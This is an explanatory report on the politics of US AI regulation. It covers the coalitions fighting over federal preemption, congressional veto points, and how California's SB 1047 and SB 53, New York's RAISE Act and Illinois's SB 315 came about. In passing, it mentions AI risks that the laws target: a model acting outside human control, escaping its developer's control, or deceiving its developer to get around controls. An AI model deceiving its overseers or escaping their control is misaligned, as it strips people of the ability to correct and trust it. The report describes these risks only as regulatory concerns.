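# The politics of AI policy in the United States and abroad

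## Who wants what from AI policy, and where it can be blocked

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments disagree about how to regulate these models because the models could bring economic growth and military advantage, but many researchers and some of the developers warn that they could also help people build weapons or break into computer networks, or could act outside human control. In the United States, the dispute is also about who should write the rules, since several states have passed AI laws but Congress has not passed a general one.

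The federal starting point was an October 2023 executive order in which President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety-test results to the government. A president can undo an executive order alone, and Donald Trump repealed Biden's on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Congress had passed no law to keep the reporting duties in force. Democrats had done little to regulate AI while they controlled Congress, as Axios noted in *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook*, although ChatGPT came out only weeks before their House majority ended. In December 2026 the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, gave as the reason for states to act (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on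 AI Regulation*, 2026).

### The coalitions

Accelerationists, many of whom call themselves pro-innovation, want companies to develop AI fast under few rules, preferably one federal set. At the start of 2026 they were strongest in the White House. They included David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mitchell's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026). The accelerationists' chief demand is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws in whole or in part. Sacks justified it by saying that 50 different state regimes would stifle innovation and endanger the American lead in AI, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Accelerationists also argue that regulation protects incumbents, because large companies can absorb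 the cost of compliance and small ones may not be able to.

They have money at stake too. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, was a major backer of Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families have sued over their teenagers' suicides. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that he and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

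The camp disagrees about what to offer in return for preemption. In *The Night Before Preemption*, written in late 2025, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who favours a compromise, said that even accelerationist operatives publicly conceded that Congress would not override state laws without replacing them. Libertarians are awkward allies for another reason. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) rejects a national ban on data centres but defends local communities' right to refuse them.

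Safety advocates mainly want to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI. They favor binding duties on frontier developers, such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. Their best-known politicians come from state legislatures, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. Much of their older funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, calls it the most influential institution around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the ways to do the most good. Some of the newer funding comes from Anthropic, a frontier developer, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules. Opponents emphasize the ties to both effective altruism and Anthropic.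 Weigel reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025) that a spokesman for Leading the Future described Bores as a tool of effective altruism.

Safety advocates disagree about how much they would concede for a federal law. Leicht has urged them to accept broad preemption in exchange for narrow, serious rules on frontier models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that offered roughly that exchange, but opposed its preemption clause because it would strip states of their own safeguards (Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026)).

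Consumer, labour and child-safety groups focus on harms that people already suffer. Clubic noted that the same House draft left out several of these: algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, deepfakes and the effects of AI on young people's mental health. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, objected that preemption would replace existing state protections with a federal framework that a divided Congress could not adapt. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Unions want to protect jobs, and two organisations of teachers and academics help fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that attacks candidates backed by the AI industry. The conservative groups include the Institute for Family Studies, whose technology director, Michael Toscano, wants the White House to listen to religious Americans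 and parents.

These groups can work against each other. Child-safety campaigners back the Kids Online Safety Act and a companion bill that would have app stores check users' ages, but privacy advocates object that age checks mean collecting more data about everyone. In June 2026 the White House and Senate Republicans tried to use the demand for such bills to win preemption of state AI laws on the same subjects. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* described talks, which Senator Marsha Blackburn reportedly led, on putting the children's bills and preemption in one package.

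Tech-sceptical populists oppose the power of large technology companies and see AI as part of that power. On the right they include Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. On the left they include Senators Bernie Sanders and Chris Murphy and much of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The two wings agree more on whom they oppose than on what to do. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, defended state AI laws on states' rights grounds in November 2025, while Sanders has called for a national ban on data centres, which would take the decision away from states and towns. Some progressives go further than Sanders. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that after the 2026 midterms Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote a post putting a pause on advanced AI development at the top of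 the Democratic agenda, and that the caucus chair, Greg Casar, endorsed it.

Right-wing populists have the harder position, because the president they support has sided with the industry. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, argues that a Republican turn against AI would break the party's alliance with technology investors, while a Democrat can simply accuse Republicans of selling workers out. The treatment of Humans First supports his argument. The group, chaired by Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, protests against data centres and claims to speak for Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that people close to the administration said the group had no influence there, and critics accuse it of being a left-aligned front. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, estimates that more than 80 per cent of Trump's base is outside the accelerationist camp,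 though that figure is convenient for him.

Among Democrats, the division is between progressives and centrists. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who worked with her on the effort, had wanted a three-year pause.

China hawks judge AI policy first by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China. Hawley is also a hawk, and his bill would ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. Accelerationists use the same language, sometimes for opposing policies. As Leicht pointed out in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Biden's officials restricted the spread of advanced chips and Sacks loosened those restrictions, both in order to win the race. UnHerd (2025) predicted that accelerationists would sound like hawks and carry on with business as usual. The hawks are less definite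 about domestic rules. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wants transparency and accountability from the large companies, but warns that over-regulation could hand the lead to China.

AI companies spend heavily on lobbying but disagree about policy. AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the large spenders. Anthropic funds campaigns for binding rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds the opposing side. Most developers said little in public about preemption in late 2025, and Leicht warned that their silence made Brockman's donations look like the whole industry's position. Nvidia has lobbied against limits on selling its chips abroad. In the summer of 2026, executives of Anthropic and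 OpenAI privately told officials that Chinese firms were "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' output. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry open letter amid talk of a ban on open-source models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). Each position fits the company's commercial interests, since cheap Chinese models take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model.

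The table gives each group's usual position. A dash means that the works named above attribute no common position to the group.

| Group | Preemption | Frontier safety rules | Chip exports to China | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | For | Against, or a light federal framework | White House wing for sales | For |
| Safety advocates | Against; some would trade | For | — | — |
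| Consumer, labour and child-safety groups | Mostly against | For, with everyday harms included | — | Some want new laws |
| Populists, right | Mostly against | For, including liability | Against | For limits |
| Populists, left | Against | For; some want a pause | Want Nvidia's dealings investigated | For a moratorium |
| China hawks | No single line | Some transparency, light burden | Against | — |
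| AI companies | Trade group for one national standard | Split | Nvidia for | For |

The sides are different in every column. On preemption, accelerationists and the trade association oppose almost everyone else. On chips, Republican hawks side with Democrats against a Republican White House. On data centres, the Tea Party veteran and the progressive state senator are on the same side, and Casar has been seeking to work with libertarian Republicans on government surveillance. Such pairings predate the current dispute. Lawfare (2024) listed Hawley working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on antitrust, and Blackburn with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on children's safety online. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the alignments within both parties became clearer after Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told his administration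 to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them.

### The veto points

A bill in Congress normally goes first to a committee, whose chair can decline to take it up. AI touches commerce, the courts, taxation and foreign affairs, so several committees can claim jurisdiction over AI bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the midterms Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A change of majority also changes the committee chairs. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee under the Republicans, wanted to end state regulation of AI. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to succeed him, has proposed independent audits of models before release.

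The Senate floor is the next place a bill can be blocked. Senators can prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so 41 can stop a bill that a majority supports. The Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so they will need four Republicans if none of their own members defects. The White House would need 16 Democrats in the Senate to pass a preemption bill. It would also need as many as 45 in the House, where the Democrats won at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 and will control the timetable.

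The president can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain a veto. Democrats would have to win over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives for an override. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", and added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)).

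Supporters of a bill can get around some of these obstacles. The Senate can pass a budget reconciliation bill by simple majority, and in 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into one, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of a weaker proposal also try to attach it to a must-pass bill, which Congress expects to pass every year and a president has strong reasons not to veto. Examples are the defence authorisation act and the twelve bills that fund the government. But party leaders negotiate the final text, and a single influential legislator can block a contentious addition, as Leicht observed in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026).

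Governors can also veto state bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Courts are the last place a policy can be blocked, and they can stop either side. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI law, while Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the president's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

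A bill is easier to block than to pass because opponents need to stop it at only one stage. As a rough illustration, suppose that a bill must clear a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then win the president's signature, with a 70 per cent chance at each of these five stages. If the chances were independent, it would become law about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). In practice, a bill with wide support tends to do well at every stage, so this figure is too low for a popular bill.

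Who benefits from gridlock in Congress depends on which rules apply without a new law. State AI laws stay in force, which helps opponents of federal preemption. There are also no binding federal safety rules, which suits many accelerationists. The Commerce Department continues to decide which chip exports to license, so hawks who dislike its decisions need Congress to act. Data centres depend mostly on town and state decisions, so gridlock in Congress has little effect on them.

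Early in 2026 Leicht judged that congressional Democrats could wait, because they could probably get any law then available on better terms in the next Congress. He expected a short window for legislation between the midterms and the presidential primaries. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more confident and suspects that a strong frontier safety bill will pass in the first months of 2027. He argues that the bill would need only four Republican votes in the Senate. Trump's signature is less certain. Hashim thinks that defeat at the polls and softer opposition from the companies could lead him to sign, but overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers gridlock a real possibility and adds that Democrats disagree among themselves on licensing, liability and taxation. It gives the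 best odds to bipartisan measures such as children's online safety and chip controls.

### Salience and mixed motives

Political scientists distinguish voters' position on an issue from its salience, which is how much the issue affects their vote. An unpopular policy can survive if few people base their vote on it, because legislators lose few votes by supporting it. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, uses this to explain the early successes of technology investors in Republican politics. They bring money but few votes, so they do best on issues that few others care about. Cryptocurrency was one such issue, and so was AI until it became tied to jobs and child safety, where larger groups have their own demands.

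How much voters care about AI is hard to measure, because someone who worries about electricity bills, a child's chatbot or a first job may never tell a pollster that the issue is AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats local fights over land use as a proxy for such worries. In a November 2026 exit poll, more than half of voters did call AI and data centres a major factor in their choice, though Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests.

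More public attention to AI makes a vote against regulation riskier, but it does not determine which regulation passes. Leicht thinks safety advocates may lose influence within their own coalition as that attention grows. Their requests are narrow and technical, and legislators who want to be seen acting on AI can choose from many measures that are more popular.

The other idea, about motives, comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 described an odd alliance behind laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to shut. A "Baptists and bootleggers" alliance combines people who want a rule on principle with people who profit from it. The first group makes the public argument, and the second often supplies money or access.

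Most sides of AI policy combine people who believe in a cause with people who have a financial interest in it. Safety advocates who fear catastrophe share a campaign with Anthropic, which could gain if rules it already meets bind its rivals. Believers in free markets campaign alongside investors whose companies would escape regulation. When Blackburn described who wants federal rules, she named both people worried about children and holders of patents and copyrights. Financial interests suggest where an alliance might split, though they don't show that a stated reason is insincere or that the policy is bad. For example, the NO FAKES Act, one of the bills in Blackburn's talks, would protect performers against unauthorised digital copies of their voice and likeness. If Congress passed it separately, performers would have less reason to fight for the other bills.

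## How California, New York and Illinois came to regulate frontier AI

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill that would have been the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

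### SB 1047 and its veto

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

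The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. The developer judged this risk itself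 and did not need a licence under the bill, but the state's attorney general could challenge its judgement in court.

Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The liability rules were the most contentious part. Developers would have owed "reasonable care", the usual standard in American negligence law. In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similarly powerful models. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 per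 cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. A June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents. The state Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1. The committee's staff also supported it and called its requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

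Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

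Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications. He also dropped plans for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers would have to take reasonable care rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. In exchange, they would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the regulator.

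Anthropic had asked for the amendment limiting enforcement before harm occurs. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* considered it the most significant amendment and one that greatly weakened the bill, because the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until critical harm was imminent or had happened. This slightly overstates the change, since the final text still let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction without first showing harm, a power Anthropic objected to.

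The amendments won over few of the bill's critics. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) moved from "support if amended" to saying that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. In Congress, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had acknowledged the amendments two days earlier but still found substantial problems with how the bill was constructed.

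The burden of writing a safety protocol doesn't explain why Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI, which both opposed the bill. Anthropic already had a protocol, and it noted in its letter that the other two had similar policies. Liability may explain more of the split. Anthropic welcomed the link between a company's legal exposure and the quality of its protocol, but a company less confident in its protocol, or in how a jury would read it, had more reason to object.

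Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress failed to act.

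Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had supported the bill, did not believe that its narrow scope was the real reason for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he noted that Newsom had warned a few weeks earlier about the bill's chilling effect on innovation, and argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to draw a veto. He suspected that the real reason was worry about the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. These are guesses about motive, but Newsom's later conduct makes the doubt reasonable. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, applies above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, places its heaviest duties on the richest companies and takes no account of where customers use a model. Newsom either changed his mind about regulating by size or had never considered it a decisive objection. His complaint about missing evidence is much more consistent with what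 he did next.

### From liability to transparency: SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would help California develop rules for AI. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had worked at Google and recently founded the AI company World Labs; Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing and ethics; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Mowshowitz took Li's role as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had won over the governor, and he expected rules for particular uses of AI, as in the European Union. The frontier law that followed instead regulates the companies that build the models, as SB 1047 would have done.

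The group published its report in June 2025. By then Wiener had introduced SB 53. Its sponsors again included Economic Security California Action and Encode, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill quoted a warning that measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. A transparency law partly avoids this dilemma because it produces evidence. It makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but does not require approval before release. SB 53's opening findings cite the expert group's report and describe public reporting, whistleblower protection and incident reports as ways to learn about the risks.

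The Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model's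 escape from its developer's control.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. SB 1047 had no equivalent to these regular reports, so the new bill was more demanding in at least one respect.

A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so a company that promises little is less likely to violate its framework. Anthropic had warned in its 2024 letter that under transparency rules alone, companies could announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It recommended adding stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance. In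 September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which lacked those additions.

The two bills also differ on when a company must report an incident. Under SB 1047, a company had to report the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under that provision, a foreign intelligence service could steal a company's most dangerous model and the company would have nothing to report until somebody was hurt. SB 53 does cover one kind of warning sign, which is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke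 such deception.

OpenAI's public position also softened, though less than Anthropic's. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to align California's rules with national and emerging global standards and warned of a patchwork of state laws. SB 53 met part of that request. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter, though companies must still publish their frameworks. The law also preempts new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's letter influenced either provision, but both served the company's stated interest in uniform rules.

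### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. This version was closer to SB 1047. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. The state could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same maximum penalties for a model with exactly $100 million in computing costs.

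Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with California's, then settled with legislators on a less extensive rewrite. New York governors can make such deals by signing a bill after legislators agree to pass a "chapter amendment" that changes it in the next session. Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge the act.

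Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's revenue test for large developers (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The revenue test changes which companies the law covers. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers could spend far more than $100 million on training a model and still avoid the duties for large developers, while a profitable company just above the operations threshold would face them.

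In its amended act, New York departed from California's law by giving its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, so officials can add detail without returning to the legislature. California's law gives no agency comparable power over frontier developers. New York also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), a machine-written news analysis. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

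### Illinois adds independent audits

Illinois modeled its law on the other states' laws and added an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety plan. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026, according to NBC News figures cited by the blog anintent. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. At the ceremony he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

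Illinois's audit duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Auditors will check whether a company complies with its own published framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. SB 1047 would have given auditors the harder task of assessing compliance with the bill's own requirements, including whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

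Audits also require qualified and independent auditors, a need that two California measures of September 2026 address. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to approve private bodies that would certify AI systems. As an incentive, certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm, which critics of the industry could see as a liability shield. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that analysed SB 1047, wrote AB 1405, which began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors with standards for their conduct. Her plan would regulate the auditors without rewarding the companies that hire them.

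The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws. The column for New York describes the act as amended in March 2026.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025–26) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same two tiers as California | Frontier developers; audits only above $500 million in revenue |
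| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests before release; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file disclosures with the state | Publish a safety framework; disclose safety practices |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | Significant safety incidents |
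| Maximum penalties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages | No new duty of care; existing remedies remain | Modelled on California | Only the attorney general enforces the act |

### Why the later bills passed

The narrowing of the bills explains the governors' decisions better than the legislatures'. Both chambers in California approved SB 1047 in August 2024, and New York's legislature passed the stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. In each state the governor was the obstacle and later accepted a bill with lower penalties and no broad liability rule. Weakening the Californian bill doesn't seem to have won over more senators. Eight voted against SB 53 in its final Senate vote, compared with one against SB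 1047 in its first Senate vote, although that vote came before the companies' letters of August 2024. Governors have more reason than most legislators to fear that a large employer will leave the state. Newsom began his veto message on SB 1047 by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Illinois does not fit this explanation well, since its legislators required audits, which Newsom and Hochul had left out, and passed the bill almost unanimously. But the audits are narrower than those in SB 1047, and the bill did not bring back SB 1047's liability rules. Governors may have been willing to accept more paperwork and outside checks as long as developers did not owe a new legal duty to prevent catastrophes.

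Companies' support for uniform rules better explains why the laws are similar than why the first one passed. When Newsom signed SB 53, no other state had a frontier AI law for it to match, and Anthropic's support had failed to save SB 1047. By the time Hochul renegotiated the RAISE Act, however, developers were preparing to comply with California's law. Each departure from it in New York would have added to their costs, so copying it gave them less reason to fight. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models there and across the country. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

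Companies' wish for uniform rules only partly explains the Illinois law. It gave them a reason to prefer that Illinois copy California's and New York's laws exactly, and Illinois did not. Uniformity was useful to state politicians because, if enough large states adopted the same rules, they could claim to be setting a national standard while Congress did nothing. Pritzker presented his law this way.

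Rising public concern is the hardest explanation to test. It fits the unanimous vote in the Illinois House, where Republicans joined Democrats and evidently saw little danger in supporting regulation. It explains New York poorly, because if voters had been the main force there, Hochul would have had little reason to cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent between the bill's passage and its final form. The November 2026 exit poll on AI and data centres came after all three laws, so it doesn't measure opinion at the time they were enacted. Concern may have made it harder for governors to reject every bill while leaving them free to choose a weak one, which would also fit Newsom's promise in his veto message to keep working on legislation.

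Four bills are too few to separate these causes cleanly, and the causes probably reinforced one another. The clearest pattern is that Newsom first needed a bill with less liability and more evidence behind it, and once he signed one, Hochul and Illinois legislators had a text that the Democratic governor of the largest technology state had already accepted.

### What supporters gave up

The largest concession supporters made was to give up SB 1047's rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the present California law, a developer that finds such a risk and reports it honestly can still release the model, unless its own framework or some other law prevents it. Supporters also gave up the requirement that developers keep the ability to shut a model down, and the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. SB 53's special whistleblower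 protections are narrower too, covering employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and some unpaid advisers.

Penalties fell by more than the headline figures suggest. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training, keeping pace with the industry. SB 53 sets a fixed maximum of $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the law counts as large. A fine of that size is unlikely on its own to deter a frontier developer, though a company could commit several violations, and the bad publicity might hurt it more than the fine.

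Supporters gave up less on liability than it might seem. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so victims of an AI disaster could still sue for negligence, and a developer's published framework could help them show what it had promised to do. They did lose a statute directing courts to compare a developer's precautions with those of its rivals. Without it, lawyers would have to argue from general principles about who is responsible when a third party misuses a model, and neither they nor the companies would know the answer in advance.

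In return, supporters got laws that took effect and that other states could build on. Illinois has already restored a form of the audit that California dropped. This approach depends on states remaining free to add to one another's laws, and SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so Congress could override them before they start.

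## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Congress has not yet passed a law overriding state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to put one into a budget bill and then into the defence bill. After both attempts failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In 2026, his aides looked for more popular bills to which they could attach such a measure to get it through Congress.

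### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that contained most of Trump's tax and spending agenda and a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules don't allow such bills to include provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue.

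Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, met that rule by turning the ban into a condition on funding. Under his text, a state could still regulate AI, but it could not then draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). The money was to go through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet access.

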